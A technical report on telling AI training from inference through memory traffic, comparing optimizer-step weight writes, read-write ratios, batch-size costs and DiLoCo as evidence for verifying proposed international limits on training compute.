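# Weight Writes and Memory Read-Write Ratios as Evidence of AI Training

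## What training and serving write to memory

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine what text the model produces from a given input. Training changes the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. During serving, also called inference, the finished model answers requests and its weights stay fixed. The same chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), can do both jobs. Both jobs involve constantly reading the weights from memory, but only training has to write new weights.

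That difference matters for agreements about AI because several proposals would limit the training of new models while letting everyone keep using today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs), requires approval and monitoring above 10²², and preserves access to current AI applications. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set a threshold for prohibited training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and four leave the number open. Enforcing any threshold requires finding out what the chips in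 a data center are doing, and for Scher and colleagues the first step is to distinguish inference from training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a setting in which an operator runs a chip and declares what it is doing, and a verifier who does not trust the declaration must check that the chip does nothing else. Looking for changes to the weights is an obvious method, but it is so far undeveloped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a long catalogue of verification methods, has a short entry on "modification of weights in memory". It rates the feasibility as medium, allows up to three years for development, and lists both implementation and reliability as unclear. Whether the method can work depends on what a chip writes to memory, and how much, during training and serving.

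### How training changes the weights

An AI chip keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of ordinary DRAM mounted beside the processor. A circuit called the memory controller carries out every HBM read and write. The processor also has small caches for recently used data, but the weights take up many gigabytes and do not fit, so the chip has to fetch them from HBM repeatedly.

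The running example is a model with 8 billion parameters, built like Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on a single NVIDIA H200 GPU. The H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The resident weights (the copy in the chip's memory) are stored as 16-bit numbers, which are two bytes each, so they take up 16 GB.

Training goes in rounds. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers, each of which multiplies its input by a block of weights and passes the result to the next. These intermediate results are called activations, and the chip stores many of them because the backward pass needs them. The chip then compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes an error. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight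 changed slightly. The two passes read weights and write activations and gradients to memory, but they don't change the weights.

The change comes in the optimizer step. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. The usual choice for language models is Adam, or its close variant AdamW, which first smooths the gradients over time. *FOAM* (2025), a paper on reducing Adam's memory use, writes the rule as follows, where W is the weights, G the gradient and t the number of the step:

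M(t) = β₁ · M(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · G(t)

V(t) = β₂ · V(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · G(t)²

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · M(t) / √(V(t) + ε)

M is a running average of the gradient, and V is a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, η sets the step size, and ε keeps the result of the division from becoming too large when V is near zero. M and V make up the optimizer state, which adds two numbers to memory for every weight being trained. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) lists the optimizer state among the main uses of a chip's memory during training.

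Each of the three lines replaces an old value with a new one, so an Adam step overwrites both averages and the weight itself for every weight being trained. Operators can delay the step by first summing the gradients of several small batches (gradient accumulation), but they cannot skip it, because the model does not change without optimizer steps. Kimpson likewise counts a five-second measurement window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step.

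### The bytes in one optimizer step

How much memory traffic this causes depends on the number formats. A common arrangement, mixed precision, uses 16-bit weights and gradients for the forward and backward passes, where speed matters, and keeps a second, 32-bit "master" copy of the weights for the update, where small changes would otherwise disappear in rounding. The two averages are 32-bit as well. For each parameter, the optimizer step then moves these bytes:

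| Data | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 0 |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of its square, 32-bit | 4 | 4 |
| Working copy of the weight, 16-bit | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

For 8 billion parameters, the update therefore reads 112 GB and writes 112 GB. At 4.8 terabytes per second, moving that 224 GB takes at least 47 milliseconds, and usually longer, because software rarely reaches the bandwidth on the data sheet. *FORGE* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run the update, measured a plain implementation of AdamW at 24% of the memory's peak bandwidth and its own at 74%. At 24%, the update would take nearly 200 milliseconds.

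The weights, gradients, master copy and averages together occupy 128 of the chip's 141 GB, which leaves little room for activations. Real runs spread this data over many chips, but the number of bytes per parameter stays the same.

Other number formats give different totals. For training in which every number has 16 bits, *FORGE* counts 16 bytes of memory traffic per parameter, because the weight, the gradient and the two averages are each read once and written once. (That count includes writing the gradient, which the table above assigns to the backward pass.) Its own method merges the backward pass with the optimizer, so gradients stay inside the processor and traffic drops to 12 bytes. The remaining traffic comes from reading and rewriting the averages and the weights. Some versions of Adam shrink the averages by storing them in 8 bits, and some optimizers use fewer numbers per weight.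 Training must still write the new weights to memory. In the example, these are the last 2 bytes in the table and account for 16 GB of the 112 GB written. A smaller number format could reduce that amount but not eliminate it.

### What a server writes

A server handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which are needed to process all later tokens. The chip stores them in the key-value (KV) cache, which both phases share, so that it doesn't have to process the entire text again for each new token.

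*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of one token's entry as 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number. The published configuration of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8 KV heads (the units that produce keys and values), each with dimension 128. With 16-bit numbers, each token's entry is therefore 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) uses the same figure in its estimate for a model of this size.

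Suppose the H200 is serving 64 users, each with 2,000 tokens of text so far, and runs one decode step, which gives every user one new token. It reads the weights once for all 64 users, which is 16 GB, and every user's KV cache, which is 64 × 2,000 × 131,072 bytes, or 16.8 GB. Reading the total of about 33 GB takes about 7 milliseconds. (*Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling* would subtract 1 GB, since the chip looks up only a few rows of the table that turns input tokens into numbers.) The chip writes one new KV entry per user, 64 × 131,072 bytes in all, or about 8 MB. It therefore reads roughly 3,900 bytes for each byte it writes. In the time of one optimizer step, it could run nearly seven such decode steps and would write less than 60 MB of new KV entries, while the optimizer writes 112 GB.

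The ratio moves with the load in a way that the accounting of Niu and colleagues makes easy to see. Write M for the bytes of weights, B for the number of users, K for the bytes in a KV entry and L for the tokens of context per user. Then

reads per write = M / (B × K) + L

which in the example is about 1,900 + 2,000. More users shrink the left-hand term, because they share one reading of the weights, but they do nothing to L. So long as KV entries are all that the server writes, the ratio cannot fall below the length of the context, however busy the server gets. With a single user it is above 120,000. Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues (2025), in *Managed-Retention Memory*, put it more cautiously at over 1,000 to 1, but they assumed entries of up to a few megabytes per token, many times the size of Llama's.

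Measured reads match this account closely. Niu and colleagues profiled three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on NVIDIA's GH200 and found that reads differed from the combined size of the weights and KV cache by less than 0.2% on average. In *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026) measured memory traffic on a server running Mistral 7B on a desktop system, which uses a slower type of memory than HBM. After a prompt of 1,510 tokens, each decoded token required 13.47 GiB of reads (a GiB is about 1.07 GB), compared with the 13.45 GiB predicted from the sizes of the weights and cache.

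Decoding can write more to memory than the new KV entries, so the 8 MB is a minimum. Niu and colleagues note these additional writes but leave them out of their model. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) found that decode writes grow by up to 100 times if the chip also sends its intermediate data to memory. This data includes the scores the model gives every entry in a vocabulary of about 128,000 before picking a token. For 64 users, the scores take up 16 MB in 16-bit numbers, twice as much as the KV entries. Whether they reach HBM or stay in the cache depends on the software. In the worst case, a hundredfold increase in writes would lower the read-write ratio from 3,900 to about 40, still far above the optimizer's 1 to 1.

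None of these writes change the weights. Legtchenko and colleagues call the weights "effectively a non-mutable data structure," and Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe them as frozen during inference. In *SlipStream* (2026), the server writes them once, at loading, and reads them at every decode step. These hardware researchers want cheaper memory for serving, including flash built for read-mostly data, and weights that are never rewritten suit that purpose. They describe how ordinary servers behave, and had no reason to consider an operator with something to hide. Even for ordinary servers, Li, Abdurraman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memory Specialization*, say only that the weights are "typically" immutable, and some services do update a model while it runs.

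### Why the ratio for the whole chip separates badly

The ratio of memory reads to writes is one to one for the optimizer step, the most write-heavy part of training, and somewhere between 40 and 4,000 to one for decode, the most read-heavy phase of serving. Most of a training run and much of serving consist of other work, so the gap between these ratios does not provide an easy test for training.

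Prefill complicates the comparison because, as Ma and Patterson describe, it is similar to training in that the chip works on all input tokens at the same time. The chip can load a block of weights once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens before it needs the next block. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found in its profiles that prefill reuses the weights it has loaded, while decode fetches them from memory again for every step. Prefill therefore needs few reads per token, but its writes per token are not low, because every token still produces activations and a KV entry, and the activations of so many tokens overflow the cache and go out to memory.

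Panigrahy and colleagues measured prefill on their Mistral server. Processing the 1,510-token prompt took 0.40 seconds, read 38.2 GiB and wrote 7.9 GiB, a ratio of a little under 5 to 1. They attribute the writes mostly to the KV cache and the activations, but at 128 KiB per token the KV cache comes to only 0.18 GiB, so nearly all of the 7.9 GiB must be activations. The true write figure may be somewhat lower, because their counters sit at the processor's cache, where data that the chip overwrites before it reaches memory can count more than once. The measurement also covers only one model on one small machine. Still, an overcount would have to be enormous to bring prefill's read-write ratio close to decode's.

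The optimizer step is the one part of training with no counterpart in serving, and its share of the memory traffic shrinks as the batch grows. As a rough calculation, at the measured rate of about 5.6 MB written per token, prefill of 20,000 tokens writes 112 GB, as much as the entire optimizer step in the example. An H200 needs a third of a second to process that many tokens at its peak arithmetic rate, and perhaps a second in practice. If a training forward pass over the same 20,000 tokens has the same traffic as prefill, that pass and one optimizer step together have a read-write ratio of about 3 to 1. With 200,000 tokens before the optimizer step, the ratio is about 4.5 to 1, compared with 4.8 to 1 for prefill alone. This calculation leaves out the backward pass, which has bulk reads and writes of its own and could raise or lower the ratio.

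If a server does both prefill and decode, a verifier can average over a longer period so that decode outweighs prefill. The request in the Mistral experiment went on to generate 200 tokens, at 13.47 GiB of reads each, and the read-write ratio over the whole request was at most about 350 to 1. *HBFSim* (2026), a paper on simulating flash memory for AI chips, states that almost every byte an inference server moves is read rather than written, which holds for averages like this one. But operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, as both Ma and Patterson and *SlipStream* report, and a prefill server has no decode to average in. If it behaves like the Mistral server did during prefill, about one in six of the bytes it moves is a write, even if it does no training. Any threshold lenient enough to pass it would probably pass a lot of training as well. Averaging also helps an operator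 who mixes a little training into a great deal of decode.

Loading a model has a higher ratio of writes to reads than even the optimizer step, which does not write more than it reads. During loading, the chip writes 16 GB of weights and reads very little, so an honest server briefly writes more than it reads.

The read-write ratio still has one use, which is to check an operator's declaration that a certain chip does only decode. Decode alone means a ratio in the tens at the very least. A steady ratio of 3 to 1 would contradict the declaration, but it would not show whether the undeclared work was training or prefill.

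### Ratio, weight writes and changed values

It helps, then, to keep apart three markers that discussions of "memory writes" easily run together.

The whole-chip read-write ratio is all bytes read divided by all bytes written. A verifier can compute it from those two totals without knowing what any of the data is, but a GPU's standard readings don't include them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) lists nine readings that are always available on NVIDIA's GPUs. They include memory used and memory utilization, but none counts the bytes read from or written to the chip's own memory. Panigrahy and colleagues point out that memory utilization is the share of time in which the memory was busy. They had to assemble their byte counts from five counters in the processor's cache.

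The weight write frequency is how often the chip rewrites the addresses that hold the resident weights. Prefill doesn't complicate this measure, because activations and KV entries are written elsewhere. Prefill and decode both read the weight region many times without writing to it, while an optimizer step rewrites the whole region. The verifier therefore only has to distinguish some writes from none, rather than judge whether a read-write ratio of 3 to 1 is suspiciously different from 5 to 1.

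To count weight writes, the verifier needs a map of which memory addresses hold weights, because a write command carries an address and some data but no label that separates a weight from an activation. Current HBM systems move data in pieces of 32 bytes, according to *RoMe* (2025), which proposes a simpler memory interface for language models, and the example's weights fill 500 million such pieces. The verifier has to get the map from the operator or work it out from the traffic. Working it out may be feasible, since weights sit in large blocks (all but one of the weight matrices in the model Grok-1 exceed 12 MB, *RoMe* reports) and the chip reads them in sequence. The map can also go out of date, because training software doesn't have to put the new weights at the old addresses. Only write commands from the processor should count, not the refreshes that memory performs because DRAM cells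 leak charge. In a refresh, the memory reads and rewrites its contents without changing them, and it refreshes all of them every 32 milliseconds in the current DDR5 standard, according to Li and colleagues.

To check whether the stored values changed, rather than how much was written, a verifier compares the contents of the weight region at two moments and doesn't need to monitor the traffic in between. One way is to take a hash each time, which is a short fingerprint that differs if any bit of the data differs. A chip that overwrites its weights with identical values writes 16 GB but leaves the hash the same. Individual weights can also stay the same during training, because an update to the 32-bit master copy can be too small to survive rounding to 16 bits, and the chip then writes the same working value back. But an ordinary training step changes a great many of the 8 billion weights,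 and a change to any one of them is enough to alter the hash.

For the model on the H200, with the prefill ratio borrowed from Mistral 7B, the markers line up like this:

| Activity | Bytes read per byte written, whole chip | Writes to the weight region | Stored weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer step | 1 | one full rewrite | yes |
| Forward pass in training | about 5, if it resembles prefill | none | no |
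| Prefill | about 5 | none | no |
| Decode, 64 users | about 40 to 3,900 | none | no |
| Loading a different model | below 1 | one full rewrite | yes |

On every marker, loading a new model (the last row) resembles an optimizer step more than it resembles serving. A verifier who sees a full rewrite and a new hash cannot tell from those two facts whether the chip computed the new weights or copied them from storage. The remaining evidence is how often rewrites happen. Legtchenko and colleagues, estimating how much wear such replacements would cause in new kinds of memory, assumed one bulk overwrite an hour in their conservative case and one a second in their intensive case, and described current practice as hours or more between replacements. At that pace, a server is easy to distinguish from an ordinary training run, where optimizer steps usually follow each other within seconds. Frequency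 would not distinguish the two if a server replaced its model every second, or if a training run could make do with one optimizer step an hour.

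## A large pretraining run: how rarely can weights be rewritten?

Pretraining is the longest stage in making a language model. The model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. A server also writes weights when it reloads its model, so weight writes distinguish a pretraining run only if optimizer steps happen much more often than reloads. Published details of recent runs show how often the steps happen, and research on batch sizes shows how much less efficient training would be if they were spaced out.

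### The interval between steps

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs that trained a model of 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights, so each token uses 13 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the run took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

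The batch size is the number of tokens that the whole cluster processes between two optimizer steps. Trinity's was 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 100.7 million tokens, for the first 4.9 trillion tokens, and 16,384 sequences, or 134.2 million tokens, after that. The number of steps follows by division:

4.9 trillion / 100.7 million ≈ 48,700 steps

12.1 trillion / 134.2 million ≈ 90,200 steps

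That makes about 139,000 steps. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, a blog post about the same run, pretraining took 33 days, so the cluster averaged one step about every 20 seconds, including downtime. The engineers set an alarm to go off if no step finished within three minutes. By comparison, a server that replaced its model every hour would make 792 full rewrites in 33 days.

Each rewrite takes 1.3 milliseconds at the H200's memory speed. Groups of 128 chips share one copy of the model, so each chip holds roughly 3 billion weights, or 6 GB as 16-bit numbers. A monitor that sampled memory traffic at random moments would nearly always miss the rewrite, so it would have to count every write, or compare the contents of the weight region at two moments more than about 20 seconds apart. About three in four of Kimpson's five-second windows would also contain no rewrite.

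The same division gives the number of steps in other runs. *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *Nemotron-H* (2025) are technical reports on large open models, and *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a small family of Romanian-language models.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Optimizer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 101 million, later 134 million | 139,000 |
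| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 231,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 101 million | 447,000 |
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | 15.1 trillion | 34 million | 450,000 |
| Nemotron-H, 56 billion parameters | 20 trillion | 6.3 million | 3.2 million |
| Neurograf, 6 billion parameters | 131 billion | 2.1 million | 62,500 |

These counts include only the steps that led to the finished model, and a run can execute many more. The *K2-Horizon* team saved a copy of the model every 250 steps and went back to a saved copy when the training error jumped. At one point they restarted from the same copy more than forty times. Each restart adds another full rewrite, because it loads the old weights back into memory.

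How often the weights change depends on the batch size and how quickly the cluster processes each batch. Neurograf's batch is one sixty-fourth the size of Trinity's, but its published settings imply a cluster of only four GPUs, so its weights change less often, every 42 seconds. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained in 2024 on a much larger cluster, changed every six seconds by a rough estimate.

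Developers have a lot of freedom in choosing the batch size. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models that each trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, but one took 3.5 million steps and the other 2 million, solely because their batch sizes differed. Batches have also grown over the years. *The Life of a Token* (2026) reports that GPT-3, from 2020, used about 3.2 million tokens per step, which is a fortieth of Trinity's later batch.

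### Gradient accumulation

If the activations of a whole batch don't fit in a chip's memory, the operator splits the batch into micro-batches. The chip runs the forward and backward passes on the first micro-batch and stores the gradients in a buffer that has one number for every weight. It processes each later micro-batch with the same weights and adds the new gradients to the buffer. After the last micro-batch, the optimizer reads the sums and rewrites the weights once, and the buffer is reset to zero. Apart from rounding, the new weights are the same as if the chip had processed the whole batch at once.

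*The Life of a Token* gives a worked example with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a single GPU. The GPU has room for 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time, and the target batch is 524,288 tokens, so the GPU processes 16 micro-batches before each update. At the measured 105,000 tokens per second, the weights change every five seconds.

Operators with few chips need accumulation the most. Neurograf's four GPUs process 256 micro-batches per step. Nemotron-H spread a batch of 768 sequences over 768 copies of the model, so each copy had one sequence per step and nothing to accumulate. Trinity was in between, with six and later eight sequences per chip. Long gaps between weight writes are therefore normal for an honest trainer with modest hardware, and a verifier shouldn't read them as a sign of concealment.

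Accumulation makes weight writes rarer, but the chip has to write to the gradient buffer instead. Take the 8-billion-parameter model again, this time with gradients stored as 32-bit numbers. Each micro-batch writes 4 bytes per parameter to the buffer, or 32 GB. The optimizer step writes another 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, but only once every N micro-batches. For a model with P parameters:

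writes per micro-batch = 4 × P + 14 × P / N

This counts only writes to buffers with an entry for every parameter, and leaves out activations. In the example, with all amounts in GB per micro-batch:

| Micro-batches per step | Gradient buffer | Optimizer step | Total | New 16-bit weights, within the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 112 | 144 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 28 | 60 | 4 |
| 16 | 32 | 7 | 39 | 1 |
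| 256 | 32 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 0.06 |

With 16 micro-batches, writes to the weights fall by 94%, but total writes fall by only 73%, and no amount of accumulation gets the total below 32 GB. (The 32-bit buffer brings the memory needed to 144 GB, a little more than one H200 has, so a real run would spread the model over at least two chips. The bytes per parameter would be the same.)

In Neurograf's run, someone watching only the addresses of the weights would see no writes for 42 seconds at a time. During that time, the chips finish a micro-batch and add to their gradients about six times a second. In *Kimi K2*, the gradient buffer is twice the size of the weights. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, and its 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradient buffer together fill about 6 terabytes across 256 GPUs. The buffer takes up about 16 GB on each GPU.

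So a verifier could also look for the gradient buffer. Each update to the buffer reads the old value and writes the new sum to the same address. A server has no obvious reason to do that over tens of gigabytes several times a second, since its KV entries don't change once written. But the verifier would need to know which addresses the writes go to, because the total amount written is not unusual. At the rate Panigrahy and colleagues measured for prefill, a forward pass over 8,192 tokens writes about 46 GB of activations, more than the 32 GB for the gradients.

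The 32 GB is also per micro-batch, and an operator can make the micro-batches bigger. Bigger micro-batches need more memory for activations, and that memory is scarce. The Kimi K2 run already had to recompute some activations instead of storing them, compress others to 8 bits and move the rest to the host computer's memory. Storing gradients as 16-bit numbers would halve the floor, but summing many small numbers in that format could reduce accuracy. *Kimi K2* and *K2-Horizon* describe summing gradients in 32 bits. The method in *FORGE* removes the gradient buffer by updating the weights during every backward pass, so it can't be combined with gradient accumulation.

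### Dividing the optimizer among chips

In the simplest kind of parallel training, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The chips average their gradients over the network, then each runs the same optimizer step on its own copy. In the example, 64 chips each write the same 112 GB per step.

Large runs avoid this duplication by sharding, which makes each chip responsible for a share of the parameters. The lightest version, called ZeRO-1, divides only the optimizer's data. With 64 chips, each keeps the master copy and running averages for one sixty-fourth of the weights and updates only those. It then sends its new 16-bit weights to the others and receives theirs. A chip's writes per step fall from 112 GB to 17.5 GB, but 16 GB of the remainder is the working copy of the weights, which it still rewrites in full. *Kimi K2* and *Nemotron-H* both describe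 dividing the optimizer state this way. When the Kimi team trained on a small number of machines, it could also move part of the optimizer state to the host's memory, which takes those writes off the chip, though the new weights still have to be sent back to it.

Full sharding (ZeRO-3) divides the weights and gradients as well. *K2-Horizon* describes how the chips gather one layer's weights from each other, use them, discard them and go on to the next layer. They do this once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Each chip then adds up gradients only for its own share of the weights. In the example, the optimizer step now writes 1.75 GB per chip, including 0.25 GB of new 16-bit weights. But if all the gathered layers go through HBM, each chip also writes 16 GB of gathered weights in each pass, or 32 GB per micro-batch.

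| Arrangement, 64 chips | Writes per chip in one optimizer step | New weights within that | Borrowed weights written per micro-batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy on every chip | 112 GB | 16 GB | none |
| Optimizer state divided | 17.5 GB | 16 GB | none |
| Everything divided | 1.75 GB | 0.25 GB | about 32 GB |

Full sharding makes optimizer steps harder to detect, because the chip constantly writes weights that have not changed, and the writes that mark a step become a small part of the traffic. A monitor that cannot distinguish the chip's permanent share of the weights from the layers it temporarily copies from other chips would report weight writes all the time. Those reports might still be useful evidence of training. An inference server that worked this way would have to move the whole model over the network for every decode step, so an honest operator has little reason to run one.

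Sharding doesn't change how often the model is updated. Every chip still updates its share of the weights at every optimizer step.

### The critical batch size

An operator who wants less frequent steps without slowing down the cluster has to use larger batches. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all possible training text. A larger batch gives a better estimate, so the optimizer can take a larger step. While batches are small, doubling their size gets the model equally far in about half as many steps, with about the same total data. As batches grow, the extra tokens add less and less new information about the gradient, and the operator needs more data to reach the same result.

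McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off in 2018. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tested it on language models and give the relation as follows. Let D be the tokens and S the steps needed to reach a certain loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token). D_min is the smallest number of tokens that could be enough, and S_min is the smallest number of steps. Then

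S / S_min − 1 = 1 / (D / D_min − 1)

The critical batch size is defined as B_crit = D_min / S_min. Since the batch size B is D / S, the relation can be rewritten as

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. Past that point, the amount of data keeps rising in proportion to the batch size, while the number of steps can at most halve, to S_min.

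Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras fitted these curves to hundreds of training runs. In one series, they trained a model with 610 million parameters on a fixed amount of data with different batch sizes, retuning weight decay, an optimizer setting, each time. The lowest loss was 2.563, with 252 sequences per batch. Doubling the batch size raised the loss only to 2.570, and doubling it again raised it to 2.592. With 8,064 sequences per batch, and so one thirty-second as many steps as with 252, the loss was 2.891.

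They also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in 2024 with a different training setup. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of steps needed at each batch size depends much more on the data than on the model.

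In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured a slightly different quantity, the largest batch that does no noticeable harm at a given point in training. They trained saved copies of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B for another 2 billion tokens each at various batch sizes, and counted a batch as harmless if the loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The largest harmless batch was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens). When they trained OLMo 1B again and increased the batch size along the way, it reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

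Large batches are therefore most wasteful at the beginning of a run, so a verifier can expect the most frequent weight writes then. Some developers already start with small batches and increase them during the run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes increasing the batch size to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens.

The critical batch size is harder to determine for the largest runs, because nobody can afford to repeat them with ten different batch sizes. Developers extrapolate from small experiments and come to different conclusions. The *K2-Horizon* team first planned on 67 million tokens per batch. They tested scaled-down versions of that plan on three small models and found that halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. The improvement on text outside the training data was much smaller, and one of the models did slightly worse. They settled on 34 million tokens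 per batch. The Kimi team used twice as many with about the same amount of data, and Arcee used four times as many.

The optimizer may account for part of the difference. The K2-Horizon run used AdamW, while Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Trinity mostly used Muon, a newer optimizer. Sirovatka and colleagues write that Muon allows a larger critical batch size, and Arcee AI gives this as one reason for increasing the batch size partway through training. Muon's optimizer step still rewrites every weight, but it keeps only one running average per weight, so with the same number formats it writes about 10 bytes per parameter instead of AdamW's 14, excluding scratch data.

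### What one step an hour would cost

With these formulas, it's possible to estimate what it would cost to stretch the interval in a run like Trinity's. If the cluster processes r tokens per second and takes a step every t seconds, the batch size is r × t, and the formula for D becomes

training time = D_min / r + S_min × t

Every additional second between steps adds S_min seconds to the run.

The missing number is the critical batch size for 17 trillion tokens. Bergsma and colleagues quote a formula from Zhang and colleagues, 22.91 × D^0.47, for the batch size at which training needs 20% more data than the minimum. For Trinity, this gives 38 million tokens. By the definition above, that is a fifth of the critical batch size, so the critical batch size would be about 190 million tokens. The minimum number of steps is then about 53,000. The following estimates assume that the cluster runs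 at Trinity's average speed of 6 million tokens per second and, for simplicity, that the actual run used the larger batch from the start.

| Interval between steps | Tokens per batch | Steps | Duration on the same chips | Compute compared with the actual run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 seconds | 134 million | 127,000 | 33 days | 1 |
| 1 minute | 360 million | 80,000 | 56 days | 1.7 times |
| 10 minutes | 3.6 billion | 55,000 | about 1 year | 12 times |
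| 1 hour | 21 billion | 53,000 | 6 years | 67 times |

The run needs at least 53,000 steps no matter how many chips it uses, so if it has to finish in 33 days, the interval between steps cannot exceed 54 seconds.

The estimate is rough, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to a model with 302 million parameters, trained with another optimizer on far less data, and Muon may well tolerate larger batches. But the conclusion holds with very different numbers. If the critical batch size were ten times as large, one step an hour would still stretch the run to more than a year and take over 11 times the compute. With a smaller critical batch size, closer to what Merrill and colleagues measured, long intervals would require even more time and compute. For pretraining at this scale, a verifier should be prepared for gaps of a minute, perhaps several, but gaps of an hour look impractical.

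Smaller runs can rewrite their weights less often because they need fewer steps. The critical batch size grows with the square root of the data, so the minimum number of steps does too. For Neurograf's 131 billion tokens, the same calculation gives about 6,000 steps. At one step an hour, the run would take nine months and nine times the compute, but it would still need only four GPUs. By the 6-FLOP estimate, the original run used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. The slow version would use several times that threshold.

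Continuing to train an existing model can take fewer steps still. After pretraining, the *K2-Horizon* team trained their largest model to handle longer texts, and one stage of that training took 3,500 steps. At one step an hour, this stage would take less than five months, even without larger batches. The frequency of weight writes is therefore much better evidence of a large pretraining run than of later changes to a finished model.

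### DiLoCo: synchronizing rarely

The chips in an ordinary training run exchange gradients at every optimizer step, so they need very fast connections. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which makes these exchanges rare. That could help an operator spread a run over distant data centers, and it would weaken any verification method that relies on heavy network traffic between chips.

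DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called workers, which all start with the same weights. Each worker trains its own copy of the model on its own part of the data for H inner steps, usually with AdamW. It then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights, and the workers average these differences. The outer step treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, normally with momentum (a running average of earlier updates). All workers replace their weights with the result and begin the next round.

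*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) puts H in the hundreds. It reports that, in experiments with up to eight workers, DiLoCo has matched ordinary training on perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, measured on a standard collection of web text. There is a limit to how rarely the workers can synchronize. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), results get worse as H increases, because the copies drift apart and the average of their changes becomes a poorer guide to how the shared model should change.

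None of this reduces how often a worker writes its weights to memory. The equations in *AutoLoCo* (2026), a variant that adjusts H during the run, show each worker updating its local weights at every inner step. Over T rounds, a worker takes H × T training steps, as *AdLoCo* (2025) points out. In the running example, each of those steps writes the usual 112 GB, divided among the worker's chips. The outer step then overwrites the weights once more. The single-worker pseudocode in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) changes the inner weights at every step and also resets them to the result of the outer update after every H steps. With H at 100, a worker rewrites its weights 101 times in the time ordinary training would take for 100 steps of the same length.

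Later versions mostly smooth out the communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes one of them, Streaming DiLoCo, which divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. Workers can keep training while a fragment is in transit and use the result a few steps later, with little loss of quality. This lowers total and peak network traffic. The workers still have to keep pace with one another, so a slow or broken one can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo addresses this problem.

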